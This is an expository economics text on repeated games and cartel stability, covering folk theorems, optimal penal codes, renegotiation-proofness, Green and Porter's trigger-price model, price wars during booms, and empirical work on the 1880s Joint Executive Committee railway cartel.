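These rewards require three arrangements, one for each firm, in which that firm gets less than the others. Fudenberg and Maskin ensure that all three exist by assuming that the set of feasible payoffs has as many dimensions as there are players, so that each player's payoff can vary independently.

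They also show that the theorem can fail without this condition. Three players each choose between two options, and all of them earn 1 if their choices match and 0 if they don't. Two players can hold the third to zero by choosing differently from each other, so everyone's minmax payoff is zero. Yet no subgame-perfect equilibrium gives them an average payoff below 1/4. In any period, at least two players choose the same option with probability 1/2 or more, so the remaining player can earn at least 1/4 by choosing it too. If w is the worst equilibrium payoff, that player can secure at least 1/4 now and at least w afterwards. So w ≥ (1 − δ)/4 + δw, which gives w ≥ 1/4. Because the players always earn the same amount, rewarding one of them for punishing a cheat also rewards the cheat.

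Abreu, Dutta and Smith (1994), in *The Folk Theorem for Repeated Games*, replaced the dimension condition with a weaker one, that no two players have equivalent payoffs, meaning that one player's payoffs are never just a rescaled version of another's. An equilibrium has to deter only one deviator at a time, so the proof only has to separate the payoffs of a player who cheats from those of each player who might shirk the punishment. Rival firms easily meet this condition because one can gain sales at another's expense, but two firms that pooled their profits would not.

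### One punishment for each player

Abreu (1988), in *On the Theory of Infinitely Repeated Games with Discounting*, proved that equilibrium strategies don't need a different punishment for every possible offence. Any path of play that a subgame-perfect equilibrium in pure strategies can produce is also the outcome of a simple strategy profile, which consists of the agreed path and one punishment path for each player, or three paths in the duopoly. The punishment paths form a simple penal code. Whenever a player deviates, whether from the agreed path or from anyone's punishment path, play switches to the start of that player's own punishment path.

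This is because, with discounting, each player has a worst subgame-perfect equilibrium. If any credible threat deters a player from some deviation, the threat of this worst equilibrium does too, so the players can use it to punish any deviation by that player, large or small. The stick-and-carrot punishments from the last section form a simple penal code that uses the same punishment path whichever firm deviates.

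How low these punishments can push a firm's profits depends on the market. According to *Optimal Penal Codes in Price-Setting Supergames with Capacity Constraints* (1987), credible punishments can hold price-setting firms with limited capacity to their security levels, the profits they can guarantee themselves. Abreu's result also relies on players choosing simultaneously within each period. In *When the Punishment Must Fit the Crime*, Mailath, Nocke and White give examples with sequential moves in which players can support an outcome only if the punishment depends on the kind of deviation as well as on who deviated.

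### When the players know the last period

When production costs a penny a unit, cooperation in the duopoly unravels from a known final month back to the first, because the stage game has only one equilibrium. If production is free, the stage game has another equilibrium, in which both firms make 300 units and earn nothing. In a market that lasts a year, the firms can then agree to make 75 units each for eleven months and 100 each in the twelfth, and to make 300 each a month for the rest of the year if either cheats. A firm that cheats in the eleventh month gains 1,406.25 and loses 10,000 a month later, so the cartel can last eleven months.

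Benoit and Krishna (1985), in *Finitely Repeated Games*, proved more generally that, under weak conditions, a long enough finite game has subgame-perfect equilibria whose average payoffs come arbitrarily close to any feasible payoffs above the minmax level. The main condition is that each player gets different payoffs in at least two of the stage game's equilibria. In the closing periods, the players can then reward good behaviour by playing equilibria they like, or punish a cheat by playing one the cheat dislikes. Earlier on, they can use the same punishments as in an infinite game. The number of closing periods is fixed, so they hardly affect the average payoff in a long game.

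Not every player needs two equilibrium payoffs from the start. *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for the Perfect Finite Horizon Folk Theorem* (Smith 1995) gives an example with three players in which only player 3 has them. Player 3 can accept an action it dislikes in order to get its better equilibrium later, which changes the game for player 2 and gives player 2 something to lose. Players 2 and 3 can then give player 1 something to lose too. Without discounting, this takes at least 5 periods for player 2 and 19 for player 1. A player who can never be given something to lose in this way gets its static Nash payoff in every subgame-perfect equilibrium, however long the game lasts.

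An infinite horizon isn't always enough for cooperation either. In *The Folk Theorems for Repeated Games*, Benoît and Krishna (1998) consider an infinitely repeated prisoner's dilemma in which the discount factor δ gradually falls towards 1/2. Joint cooperation pays each player 2 and joint defection pays 0. If defecting against a cooperator pays 5, cooperation requires δ to be at least 0.6. The players know that δ will eventually fall below this level, so cooperation unravels from that point back to the start, even if they are very patient at first. If defecting pays 4, a δ of 1/2 is enough and the folk theorem holds. Benoît and Krishna conclude that the length of the game matters less than whether players will still have something to lose near its end.

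Small departures from perfect rationality can supply that something. Suppose duopolists who barely discount the future won't bother to cheat for a gain of 9. In the last month, they can then make 98 units each instead of the competitive 100, since the best deviation gains exactly 9. Each earns 10,192, which is 192 more than under competition. The threat of losing that 192 supports an output of 91 the month before, where cheating gains about 182. The extra profits from these two months together support an output of 80 the month before that. The firms can then sustain the full cartel in every earlier month, though the gain they overlook is less than a tenth of a percent of one month's profit. Chou and Geanakoplos proved a general result of this kind, which Benoît and Krishna extend.

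Doubt about a rival's rationality can have a similar effect. Fudenberg and Maskin add a small probability that a player is "crazy" and sticks to the agreed actions until someone deviates, then plays the static Nash outcome. If the game is long enough, a rational player imitates the crazy type until near the end, because it would lose many periods of cooperation by revealing itself early. Different kinds of craziness support different outcomes, so Fudenberg and Maskin suggested that economists might judge an equilibrium by the kind of craziness it needs. Benoît and Krishna reject this idea, because they can support all the folk theorem's payoffs with a single kind of irrationality that appears only near the end.

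Players can therefore collude even if they are slightly less than fully rational. But in these models they must still recognize a deviation and punish it, which a player with no model of its rivals does not do.

### Which equilibrium the firms play

The folk theorem shows that firms could collude, but not that they will. Competing every month is also an equilibrium at any δ, and raising δ towards 1 adds possible equilibrium outcomes without making any of them more likely.

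The difficulty is worse for an economist who sees only part of the game. *Folk Theorems for the Observable Implications of Repeated Games* (Rasmusen, 1992) shows that if players are patient enough and a dimension condition like the one above holds, any finite sequence of actions fits some subgame-perfect equilibrium. The players follow the sequence because they expect a good equilibrium afterwards if everyone has complied and a bad one if anyone has not. Firms might lose money for three years and still be in equilibrium. An economist therefore cannot use a price record, however long, to refute the claim that very patient firms are playing some equilibrium. Rasmusen advises anyone who uses an infinitely repeated game to explain why the players would choose the proposed equilibrium over the many others.

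The proofs also assume that each player knows the others' strategies, including how they would respond to deviations that never happen. They don't include a process by which players could learn this. In Dal Bó and Fréchette's 2011 experiment, many students kept defecting even after gaining experience, which suggests that players may not reach the profitable equilibrium by themselves.

Economists often choose among the many equilibria by assuming that players settle on one where no other equilibrium would make everyone better off. Farrell and Maskin remark that this seems to assume that players negotiate before play begins. But firms that can negotiate at the start can presumably negotiate again after someone cheats.

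### Whether firms would forgive a cheat

Firms might agree to skip a punishment. Farrell and Maskin therefore call an equilibrium weakly renegotiation-proof if the play that follows one history is never worse for both players than the play that follows another. Grim trigger fails this test, but a different punishment can sustain collusion.

The punishment must make the cheat worse off without hurting the other firm. Suppose firm 1 cheats on the cartel and then has to close for a month while firm 2 makes 150 units. Firm 2 earns 22,500, twice its cartel profit, so it has no reason to call off the punishment. Firm 1 could earn 5,625 by reopening early, but it would then have to close for another month and lose its cartel profit of 11,250. It accepts the punishment if δ is at least 1/2, which is slightly lower than the 9/17 that grim trigger needs.

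This is an instance of Farrell and Maskin's general condition for patient players in two-player games. For each player, some pair of actions must hold that player below its agreed payoff, even if it switches to its best reply, while giving the other player at least the payoff agreed for that other player. In the duopoly, the full cartel meets this condition if each firm gets more than 1/9 of the joint profit. If the punishments must also keep joint profit at its maximum, as in the one-month closure, each firm needs more than 1/4.

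Collusion between firms that set prices is more fragile. If the punisher charges a fixed price that earns it a profit, the cheating firm can undercut that price and take the profit. The punisher therefore has to randomize its price, and each firm needs at least about 32 percent of the joint profit. Farrell and Maskin also define a stricter standard, strong renegotiation-proofness, which rules out an equilibrium if the players could ever switch to a weakly renegotiation-proof one that both prefer. When δ is close to 1, no equilibrium in their price-setting duopoly meets this stricter standard.

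In the quantity duopoly, the stricter standard rules out most of the outcomes the folk theorem allows. When firms are patient, every equilibrium that meets the standard yields the full joint profit of 22,500, with each firm earning between 5,625 and 16,875. This excludes both ruinous overproduction and competition. Renegotiation therefore undermines some threats, but it also gives us a reason to expect a quantity cartel to succeed if firms can talk freely.

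Other work also suggests that renegotiation limits cooperation without ending it. Van Damme showed that cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma is renegotiation-proof at exactly the discount factors that make it subgame-perfect. Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation-Proof Equilibrium*, accept this result, which corrected a claim in early versions of their work, but note that renegotiation still restricts collusion in the quantity duopoly. Evans and Maskin (1989), in *Efficient Renegotiation-Proof Equilibria in Repeated Games*, proved that almost every finite two-player game has an efficient, weakly renegotiation-proof equilibrium if the players are patient enough. Günther (2017), in *A Note on "Renegotiation in Repeated Games"*, found and fixed an error in Farrell and Maskin's proof of their sufficient condition, which still holds.

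Some theorists dispute the assumption that players would forgive so readily. In a model by Asheim, the original agreement remains a norm to which either player can return at any time. A firm that agrees to skip a punishment therefore takes a risk. Its rival can cheat under the new arrangement and then invoke the norm, under which both firms have broken the rules and neither is punished. The firms may therefore prefer to go through with the original punishment. Pearce defines renegotiation-proofness differently, and under his definition the welfare cost of renegotiation disappears as δ approaches 1. Theorists have not settled which threats would survive renegotiation. In larger cartels, some members could also renegotiate without the rest, and Farrell and Maskin doubt that their own definitions are right for more than two players.

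## Green and Porter's trigger-price strategy

The proofs in the last section assume that every player can see what the others did, but firms often have less information. A seller can announce the agreed price and quietly give a large customer a discount. Its rivals may notice only that their own sales are down, which could also mean that the market is weak. If they start a price war after every bad month, they will often punish firms that kept to the agreement, but if they never start one, firms can cheat without being punished.

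### Secret price cuts

Stigler (1964), in *A Theory of Oligopoly*, treated the difficulty of detecting secret discounts as the main obstacle to collusion. Suppose rivals have a 1 percent chance of learning about each customer's discount. If a firm gives discounts to 100 customers, its rivals have a 63 percent chance of learning about at least one. With 1,000 customers, the chance is above 99.99 percent. A firm that wants to keep its discounts secret will therefore give them only to a few large buyers, so Stigler predicted that cartels would hold their prices better against small buyers than against large ones.

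Firms usually can't see a rival's discounts, but they can see their own customers leave. (Governments are an exception. They often open sealed bids in public, so Stigler expected collusion against them to work especially well.) Customers also leave for other reasons, so losing them is only statistical evidence of a discount. *Introduction to Stigler's Theory of Oligopoly* (2010) compares it to a game of dice. Someone who expects to lose 15 rounds out of 50 and loses 20 may be unlucky, but someone who loses 400 out of 1,000 at the same odds will suspect the die.

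Stigler calculated how much business a firm could take before its rivals became suspicious. In one case, ten sellers serve 100 buyers, and each buyer has a 90 percent chance of staying with its usual seller. A secret price-cutter can take from each rival customers worth 5.4 percent of the price-cutter's average sales, or about 50 percent from all nine together. If the nine rivals pool their information, the limit falls to about 29 percent. More buyers also make cheating easier to detect, since random gains and losses average out. With 400 buyers, the price-cutter can take only 2.4 percent from each rival.

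These figures depend on how readily firms suspect each other. Under Stigler's rule for the case without pooling, firms would suspect an innocent rival about 10 percent of the time. He assumed that firms match a discount once they detect it, which removes the reason for offering it, but he did not work out what a cartel should do about false alarms. Cartels can evidently survive this problem, since Levenstein and Suslow (2006) reviewed a wide range of empirical studies in *What Determines Cartel Success?* and concluded that many cartels last.

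### The 1984 model

Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, modeled a repeated game with false alarms, in which weak demand can look like cheating. Firms choose outputs each period, as in our duopoly, but they see only the market price, not their rivals' outputs. The price also depends on a random demand shock that firms can't observe. This is a case of imperfect monitoring, where players get a noisy signal of each other's actions.

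In the duopoly, suppose the price is θ(300 − Q), where Q is total output and θ is the shock, which averages 1 and is independent from month to month. If both firms make 75 units, the price averages 150. If one cheats by making 112.5 units, the price in a month of normal demand is 112.5. But the price is also 112.5 if both firms make 75 units and demand is a quarter below normal, so a firm that kept to the agreement can't tell the two cases apart.

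Green and Porter's firms deal with this by following a trigger strategy based on price. They produce their agreed outputs as long as the price stays at or above a fixed level, the trigger price. If the price falls below that level in period t, they all switch to their static Nash outputs for the next T − 1 periods, whatever happens to the price in the meantime. They return to the agreed outputs in period t + T and continue until the price next falls below the trigger.

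Suppose a firm makes r units in every normal period while its rivals make their agreed outputs. Let π(r) be its expected profit in a normal period, πₙ its expected profit in the static Nash outcome, and φ(r) the probability that the price falls below the trigger. The value of its future profits, V(r), then satisfies

V(r) = π(r) + δ(1 − φ(r))V(r) + φ(r)[(δ + δ² + … + δᵀ⁻¹)πₙ + δᵀV(r)].

The firm earns π(r) now. If the price stays above the trigger, it is in the same position next period. Otherwise it earns the static Nash profit for T − 1 periods before returning to that position. Solving for V(r) gives

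V(r) = πₙ/(1 − δ) + (π(r) − πₙ)/(1 − δ + (δ − δᵀ)φ(r)).

The first term is what the firm would earn by competing for ever. The second is the extra profit from restraint, which is worth less when price wars are likely or long.

Making more than the agreed output, y, raises the firm's profit this period but also makes a low price more likely. For the agreement to hold, these effects must balance at y. With primes for the effect of a small increase in output, Green and Porter's first-order condition can be written as

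π′(y) = φ′(y)(δ − δᵀ)[V(y) − πₙ/(1 − δ)].

The left side is the immediate gain from one more unit. The right side is the increase in the probability of a war times the cost of a war. At the full cartel output of 75, an extra unit adds about 75 to a duopolist's expected profit, because it sells for about 150 but lowers the price of the other 75 units by 1 each. If a war costs the firm 2,500 in today's money, the firm will keep to 75 units only if an extra unit raises the probability of a war by 3 percentage points. The firm will overproduce if the increase is smaller, and will make fewer than 75 units to reduce the risk of war if it is larger.

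This condition covers only small changes in output. The firms must also check that no large increase would be profitable. In some markets, no combination of trigger price and punishment length can support the full cartel output.

### Price wars without cheating

The condition holds for every firm in equilibrium, so no firm ever cheats. Each firm can work this out because it knows its rivals' costs and has the same information about demand. When the price falls below the trigger, the firms all know that demand was weak and that everyone kept to the agreement, but they still start a price war.

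Each firm is willing to take part in the price war, as in any Nash reversion. Green and Porter explain that the firms don't all ignore the low price, even though none of them cheated, because the prospect of war deters cheating. If firms expected one another to overlook low prices, a firm that overproduced would face no greater risk of war, so each would produce more than its share in normal periods.

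This answer assumes that firms can't meet after a bad month and agree to forgive it once. With identical firms, the equilibrium fails the weaker of Farrell and Maskin's two tests for renegotiation-proofness in the last section, because every firm is worse off at the start of a price war than in a normal period. In the earlier models, firms never had to carry out their threats as long as everyone complied. Here, punishments regularly reduce their profits even when everyone complies, so they have more reason to renegotiate.

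Green and Porter use the example of a trade association that sends its members weekly price data to illustrate how often price wars might happen. If the price has a 2.5 percent chance of falling below the trigger in any normal week, a normal spell lasts 40 weeks on average. With T = 11, the price war that follows lasts ten weeks, so the firms have about one war a year and spend a fifth of their time in price wars.

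In Green and Porter's model, price wars are part of a stable cartel, and the high prices between them would not last without them. Economists had usually interpreted a sharp fall in prices followed by a recovery as a sign that a cartel had collapsed and formed again, or that established firms were fighting off an entrant. Some argued that governments need not intervene in these markets because competition repeatedly returned without intervention.

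The model fits only markets where conditions are stable enough for firms to know the odds they face and where output is the only thing they choose. If they could divide the market by region, for example, they could see who had entered whose territory and punish that firm alone. Firms also need to watch the same signal, or they would disagree about whether a price war had begun. They could in principle reach a tacit understanding, but Green and Porter think it more natural to assume an explicit agreement, given how closely the firms must coordinate. Following the strategy is much easier than designing it, because a firm only has to watch one price and count the periods of a price war.

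### A simpler version with two price-setters

Bagwell and Wolinsky present a version of the model, based on Jean Tirole's textbook treatment, that lets us calculate the length of the price wars directly. Two firms with no costs set prices each period. With probability 1 − α, customers want two units in total and will pay up to 1 for each, and with probability α, there are no customers. If both firms charge 1 and customers appear, each sells one unit and earns 1. A firm that slightly undercuts the other sells both units and earns almost 2.

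A firm sees its own sales but not its rival's price. If it sells nothing, either there were no customers or its rival undercut it. Suppose that whenever a firm sells nothing, both firms charge zero for T periods and then return to a price of 1. (Here T is the length of the price war itself, unlike in Green and Porter's notation.) Both firms know when to start it, because a firm that undercuts knows that its rival has sold nothing.

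If V is the value of the cartel to each firm at the start of a normal period, then

V = (1 − α)(1 + δV) + αδᵀ⁺¹V,

which gives V = (1 − α)/(1 − (1 − α)δ − αδᵀ⁺¹). A firm that undercuts expects to earn 2(1 − α) now, but a war then follows whether or not customers appear, so its future is worth δᵀ⁺¹V. Undercutting doesn't pay if V ≥ 2(1 − α) + δᵀ⁺¹V. Substituting for V and rearranging gives

2(1 − α)δ + (2α − 1)δᵀ⁺¹ ≥ 1.

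If customers fail to appear in one period out of ten (α = 0.1), the condition is 1.8δ − 0.8δᵀ⁺¹ ≥ 1. At δ = 0.9, a one-period war makes the left side 0.972, which is too low, but a two-period war raises it to about 1.04. The table gives the shortest war that works at other values of δ, and what the wars cost the firms compared with charging 1 in every period.

| δ | Shortest sufficient war | Value of the cartel to each firm | Value if wars were unnecessary | Loss |
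|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 2 periods | 75.2 | 90 | 16% |
| 0.9 | 2 periods | 7.69 | 9 | 15% |
| 0.7 | 3 periods | 2.60 | 3 | 13% |
| 0.6 | 4 periods | 1.99 | 2.25 | 12% |
| 0.55 | None | – | – | – |

Less patient firms need longer price wars, and even a permanent one cannot sustain collusion if δ is below 1/(2(1 − α)), which is about 0.556 here. With no uncertainty about demand, the formula gives 0.5, the threshold from the earlier section for two firms that set prices. Uncertain demand therefore raises the patience that collusion requires, but only slightly when customers rarely fail to appear. If they fail to appear in 30% of periods, δ must be at least 0.714. If they are absent half the time or more, no δ below 1 is enough.

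Noise also makes permanent punishment expensive. The firms will sooner or later have a period without customers, and under grim trigger that would end the cartel for good. At δ = 0.9, grim trigger would cost them about 47 percent of the value of uninterrupted cooperation, compared with 15 percent for two-period price wars. Firms that know they will make mistakes therefore do better with the shortest punishment that still deters cheating.

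Even very patient firms lose profit to price wars. As δ approaches 1, the firms still need two periods of war for every ten normal ones, so they spend a sixth of their time charging nothing. They can do a little better by tossing a weighted public coin after each bad period and starting a war only if it comes up heads. At δ = 0.9, starting a two-period war after about 73 percent of bad periods reduces the loss to about 11 percent. In Bagwell and Wolinsky's analysis, no combination of war length and coin weighting gets the loss below this level at any δ. Other kinds of punishment can do better in some markets with noisy information.

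### Porter's optimal trigger price

Firms that choose outputs can also reduce the cost of price wars by colluding less. In *Optimal Cartel Trigger Price Strategies*, published in a journal in 1983, Porter (1981) asked which trigger price and punishment length would earn the cartel the most in the long run. He found that the firms should generally produce more than the output that maximizes their joint profit in a normal period.

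In the duopoly, if each firm makes 76 units instead of 75, each loses only 2 a month in expected profit, because profit is nearly flat around the joint maximum. But the immediate gain from overproducing by one more unit falls from about 75 to about 72. A slightly smaller threat is then enough to deter cheating, so the firms can lower the trigger price or shorten the price wars. Ellison (2022) argues similarly in an MIT lecture that setting the price slightly below the monopoly level costs almost nothing in normal times and noticeably reduces the temptation to cheat.

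The best output never falls as the number of firms grows or as demand becomes more variable, and with very many firms it approaches the competitive static Nash level. Stigler had informally reached a similar conclusion, that a cartel with weak enforcement must keep its price close to the competitive level. Porter's result covers only punishments in which firms return to their static Nash outputs for a fixed time, so it doesn't show that these are the best punishments available.

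### Low prices in booms

In Green and Porter's model, price wars follow unexpectedly weak demand. Rotemberg and Saloner (1986), in *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Price Wars during Booms*, argued instead that collusion is hardest when demand is strong. In their model, firms observe the state of demand before they choose their prices, and afterwards they see what everyone charged, so they can always tell who cheated.

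A boom makes cheating more tempting, but it doesn't change the punishment if each period's demand is independent of the last. This is why the earlier example with fluctuating demand required more patience. In Rotemberg and Saloner's model, firms charge less in booms, which reduces the temptation enough to sustain the agreement.

Bagwell and Wolinsky give a two-state version that applies to that example. Demand was equally likely to be 50 percent above or below its average, and two firms needed a δ of 0.6 to keep the same price in both states. Suppose the firms have no costs and customers will pay at most 1. If δ is only 0.55, the firms can still charge 1 in slumps, but the highest price they can sustain in booms is about 0.52. At that price, a firm gains about 0.39 by undercutting in a boom, which equals what it expects to lose later. At δ = 0.5 the boom price falls to about 0.33, and below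 0.5 collusion fails in both states.

The low price in a boom is part of the firms' agreement, and in these "price wars" they never have to carry out their threat of punishment. *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Business Cycles and Price Wars During Booms* (Rotemberg and Saloner, 1984), an earlier version of the article, also considers firms that can coordinate only on the monopoly price or the competitive one. These firms collude when demand is low and compete outright once it is high enough, which looks much more like an ordinary price war.

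The result is strongest when firms set prices and have constant costs per unit. When firms choose outputs, strong demand doesn't always make cheating more tempting, although it does in Rotemberg and Saloner's example with linear demand and costs. The result also assumes that demand is independent from one period to the next. If a boom means that demand is likely to keep growing, a firm that cheats has more to lose later. Bagwell and Wolinsky report that in later models with this feature, collusive prices are higher when firms expect strong growth, and that evidence from petrol stations supports one of these models.

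Rotemberg and Saloner found some support for their theory in American industry. Car production rose by 45 percent in 1955, and Timothy Bresnahan found that competitive pricing fitted that year's data, while collusive pricing fitted the data for 1954 and 1956. Between 1947 and 1981, the price of cement relative to other prices tended to fall when the economy grew faster, even though the industry's output rose. Rotemberg and Saloner admit the cement results are not conclusive, partly because the regressions leave out other influences on the price, such as the industry's capacity.

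The two theories differ mainly in what firms can see. A market could have both predictable booms and unobserved shocks, and prices could then fall for either reason. Rotemberg and Saloner thought a model with both would be very hard to solve. Economists have instead tried to find out which theory better explains the price wars of one well-documented cartel.

### The railway cartel of the 1880s

The Joint Executive Committee was a group of railways that carried grain from Chicago to the Atlantic coast. It was legal at the time and set official rates and market shares for its members. Ellison describes how the railways hired a cartel consultant, Albert Fink, who had people count the wagons leaving Chicago. Each wagon had its owner's name on it, so the railways knew how much their rivals carried. But they could not see whether a rival had secretly offered a customer a rate below the official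 one.

The railways were closer to Stigler's firms than to those in Green and Porter's main model, since they saw quantities but not prices. Green and Porter mention this kind of market too. A railway that loses traffic may have lost it because of a secret discount or a random change in demand, so the firms still have to infer cheating from a noisy signal. Green and Porter considered rail freight a good example of the conditions their model requires.

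Porter's *A Study of Cartel Stability* (1983) used 328 weeks of data, from January 1880 to April 1886. Mariuzzo and Walsh's *Commodity Market Dynamics and the Joint Executive Committee, 1880–1886* (2013) summarizes these data. The official rate averaged about 25 cents per 100 pounds and ranged from 12.5 to 40 cents. The railways carried an average of about 25,000 tons of grain a week, with weekly totals ranging from less than 5,000 to more than 76,000. The cartel had between three and five members, depending on the year.

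Low prices alone don't prove that firms have stopped cooperating, because demand or costs might have fallen. Porter separated these explanations by estimating demand and pricing together. Ships on the Great Lakes were a cheaper way to move grain, but ice closed the route every winter. The opening and closing of the lakes therefore shifted demand for rail transport, and Porter assumed that it didn't change how the railways set prices for a given demand. A switch between cooperation and a price war changed the railways' pricing but affected demand only through the price.

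Porter identified the price wars in two ways. He first used a record of whether newspapers, including the *Railway Review*, reported that one was under way. He then treated the state of the cartel as unknown and estimated it from prices and quantities. This method, a switching regression, fits two pricing equations at once, one for cooperation and one for war, and calculates the probability that the cartel was cooperating in each week. It requires an assumption about the distribution of the random errors, because otherwise a single equation with unusual errors could fit the data just as well. The cartel was stable in 203 of the 328 weeks according to the newspaper record, and in 246 according to the statistical estimates.

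Porter rejected the hypothesis that shifts in demand and costs explained all the movements in price and quantity, with no change in the railways' behaviour. The cartel therefore appears to have alternated between two kinds of pricing, as Green and Porter's model predicts. But a cartel that repeatedly collapsed and re-formed would also alternate, so distinguishing the two explanations requires knowing what started the price wars.

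Rotemberg and Saloner noticed that Porter's demand estimates showed no unexpected weakness when price wars began. They regrouped the data by year and argued that the wars had happened when demand was strong.

| Year | Porter's index of price wars | Rail shipments of wheat from Chicago to New York (million bushels) | Days the lakes were closed, April to December |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1880 | 0.00 | 4.13 | 35 |
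| 1881 | 0.44 | 7.68 | 69 |
| 1882 | 0.21 | 2.39 | 35 |
| 1883 | 0.00 | 2.59 | 58 |
| 1884 | 0.40 | 5.90 | 58 |
| 1885 | 0.67 | 5.12 | 61 |
| 1886 | 0.06 | 2.21 | 50 |

The three years with the worst price wars, 1881, 1884 and 1885, had the largest shipments. The low prices during a war could themselves have increased shipments, so Rotemberg and Saloner looked at what drove demand. The lakes stayed closed longest in 1881 and 1885. They were closed for equally long in 1883 and 1884, but the 1883 harvest was 12 percent smaller, which might explain why 1884 had a war and 1883 did not. This evidence is suggestive, but it rests on seven annual figures and on national harvests rather than harvests around Chicago. The national harvest was also smallest in 1881, even though that was a war year.

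Ellison (1994), in *Theories of Cartel Stability and the Joint Executive Committee*, returned to the weekly data to compare the two theories. Porter had given each week the same probability of cooperation, regardless of the week before. Ellison instead let the probability depend on whether the cartel was already in a price war and on events that might have triggered a change. He also allowed unexplained demand in one week to carry over into the next, so he could distinguish a surprise from a lasting shift.

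As Mariuzzo and Walsh describe the results, random shocks to demand triggered the wars. Ellison also tested four signs that a member might be cheating, such as one railway having an unusually large share of the traffic, and found little evidence that any of them started a war. He also did not find that predictable changes in demand affected prices. He concluded that the estimates give some support to Green and Porter's theory. The weak results for market shares are awkward, though, because the railways counted wagons specifically to monitor those shares.

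Mariuzzo and Walsh later measured surprises differently, by comparing the grain prices traders had expected with the prices that followed. They estimated these expectations from New York prices for future delivery. Unexpected changes in grain prices preceded the cartel's unstable periods, which supports Ellison's conclusion. But during stable periods, the railways' markups over cost followed predictable cycles in demand, in line with a later model in the tradition of Rotemberg and Saloner. Each theory may therefore explain part of the record, with surprises starting the price wars and expected demand affecting prices between them. Lobato and Walsh (1994), in *Cartel Stability and the Joint Executive Committee, 1880-1886*, had also found that both surprises and expected demand mattered. In winter, the railways' decisions to lower their official rate depended on how soon the lakes would open,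 on unexpected demand shocks and on the entry of new firms.

Debt offers another explanation for the railway cartel's breakdowns. *The JEC Revisited* (2009) compares the cartel with one in the express delivery business during the same years. The railways had large debts, while the express companies were all creditors and their cartel had no breakdowns. In a slightly modified version of the usual repeated game, firms burdened with debt are also less likely to keep a cartel stable.

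## When noisy information defeats patient players

The price wars in the last section cost even very patient firms part of their profit, but a better-designed punishment might avoid the loss. There are infinitely many possible strategies, so checking them one at a time could not settle the question. In papers published in 1986 and 1990, Dilip Abreu, David Pearce and Ennio Stacchetti found a way to consider them all together.

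### Values that support themselves

In any period, a player's average payoff combines today's profit with the value of future play, which can depend on today's signal. We can think of that future value as a promise, which is credible only if it is the value of some equilibrium.

We can avoid this circularity by testing a whole set of values at once. A set W supports a value v if we can choose an action for each player today, and a promised value from W for each possible signal, so that together they are worth v and no player can gain by acting differently. If W supports every value in it, all those values are equilibrium payoffs, because the players can deliver whichever value they were promised by using new actions and further promises from W, and so on forever. The largest such set contains the value of every equilibrium in which players respond only to signals they all see.

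In the price-setting duopoly from the last section, customers want two units and will pay up to 1 for each, but in one period out of ten no customers appear. Let δ be 0.9, and consider a set of only two average payoffs, 0 and 0.8. To support 0, both firms charge nothing today and expect 0 from then on. To support 0.8, both charge 1. If both make sales, they expect 0.8 from the next period on. If either firm sells nothing, they toss a weighted coin that keeps this expected payoff at 0.8 with probability 0.86 and otherwise ends the cartel, reducing it to 0. Before the toss, they therefore expect 0.689 on average.

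Then a firm that charges 1 expects 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.689) = 0.8. If it undercuts its rival, it expects 0.1 × 1.8 + 0.9 × 0.689, which is also 0.8, so it gains nothing by undercutting, and the values 0.8 and 0.689 are self-sustaining.

### The cost of punishing everyone

Without punishments, each firm in this market would average 0.9. Punishments lower that average to 0.8, the same 11 percent loss as in the last section. Greater patience can't reduce this loss as long as punishments apply equally to both firms.

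To see why, let g be a firm's profit per period while everyone cooperates and G its one-period gain from cheating. When nobody has cheated, a signal that starts a punishment arrives with probability f, and the punishment costs each firm D in today's money. The average payoff is then g − fD. If cheating makes the bad signal R times as likely, a cheat's expected punishment rises by (R − 1)fD, which must be at least G to deter it. So fD is at least G/(R − 1), and the average payoff is at most

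g − G/(R − 1).

The discount factor does not appear in this limit. Firms must be patient enough for a sufficiently large D to exist, but beyond that point more patience doesn't help unless it lets them use a more revealing signal. In the price-setting market, undercutting raises the chance that the rival sells nothing from 0.1 to 1, so R is 10 and the limit is 0.9 − 0.9/9 = 0.8. Even patient firms can therefore form a cartel that performs badly, or fail to form one.

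Firms that see a price can choose which prices trigger punishment. In the simplified duopoly described earlier, each firm makes either 75 or 100 units. Full collusion earns each firm 11,250 a month, and a firm that cheats gains another 1,250. If the price is 300 minus total output, plus normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 25, it averages 150 when both firms comply and 125 when one cheats.

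| Trigger price | Chance of punishment if nobody cheats | Chance if one firm cheats | R | Lowest δ at which permanent competition deters cheating | Highest average profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 | 15.9% | 50% | 3.2 | 0.846 | 10,669 |
| 100 | 2.3% | 15.9% | 7.0 | 0.898 | 11,041 |
| 75 | 0.13% | 2.3% | 16.9 | 0.980 | 11,171 |

With a lower trigger price, the firms seldom punish by mistake, but they miss most cheating, so the punishment has to be more severe. Patience helps here, because patient firms have more to lose and can use a lower trigger. With normal noise, R has no upper limit. Sannikov and Skrzypacz, in *Impossibility of Collusion under Imperfect Monitoring with Flexible Production* (2007), note that if the length of a period stays fixed, the best equilibrium in such a market approaches full collusion as the interest rate falls to zero.

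The same trade-off explains why the best symmetric schemes jump between the best and worst equilibrium values. A mild punishment deters cheating only if firms apply it after more signals, including many that are nearly as likely when everyone complies as when someone cheats. Firms do better by punishing only the most suspicious signals, as severely as they can. In a passage reproduced in *The Green-Porter model and APS(1986)* (2010), Pearce says that after one period of the best equilibrium, the players either restart it or switch to the worst one, so firms only ever produce one of two quantities. Porter had found that permanent reversion to competition is often best even among simple trigger strategies.

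Sannikov and Skrzypacz describe the worst equilibrium in quantity competition as one where firms overproduce heavily during the price war, because a low price makes a return to collusion more likely. This is a version of stick-and-carrot punishment for firms that can't see each other's output.

### Moving profit instead of destroying it

A price war after a false alarm hurts every firm. If the signal points to one firm, the cartel can instead keep its joint profit at the maximum and transfer part of that firm's share to the others. The threat of this loss still deters cheating, but a false alarm no longer reduces the cartel's total profit.

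Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Eric Maskin developed this idea in *The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information* (1994). Their central condition, identifiability, requires some combination of actions from which no deviation by one player would produce the same pattern of signals as a deviation by another. The signals can still be noisy. If a trade association publishes rough estimates of each firm's sales, unusually high sales for firm 1 suggest that firm 1 deviated. If the firms see only a market price that depends on total output, an extra unit from either firm has the same effect on the price, so they can't tell which one deviated.

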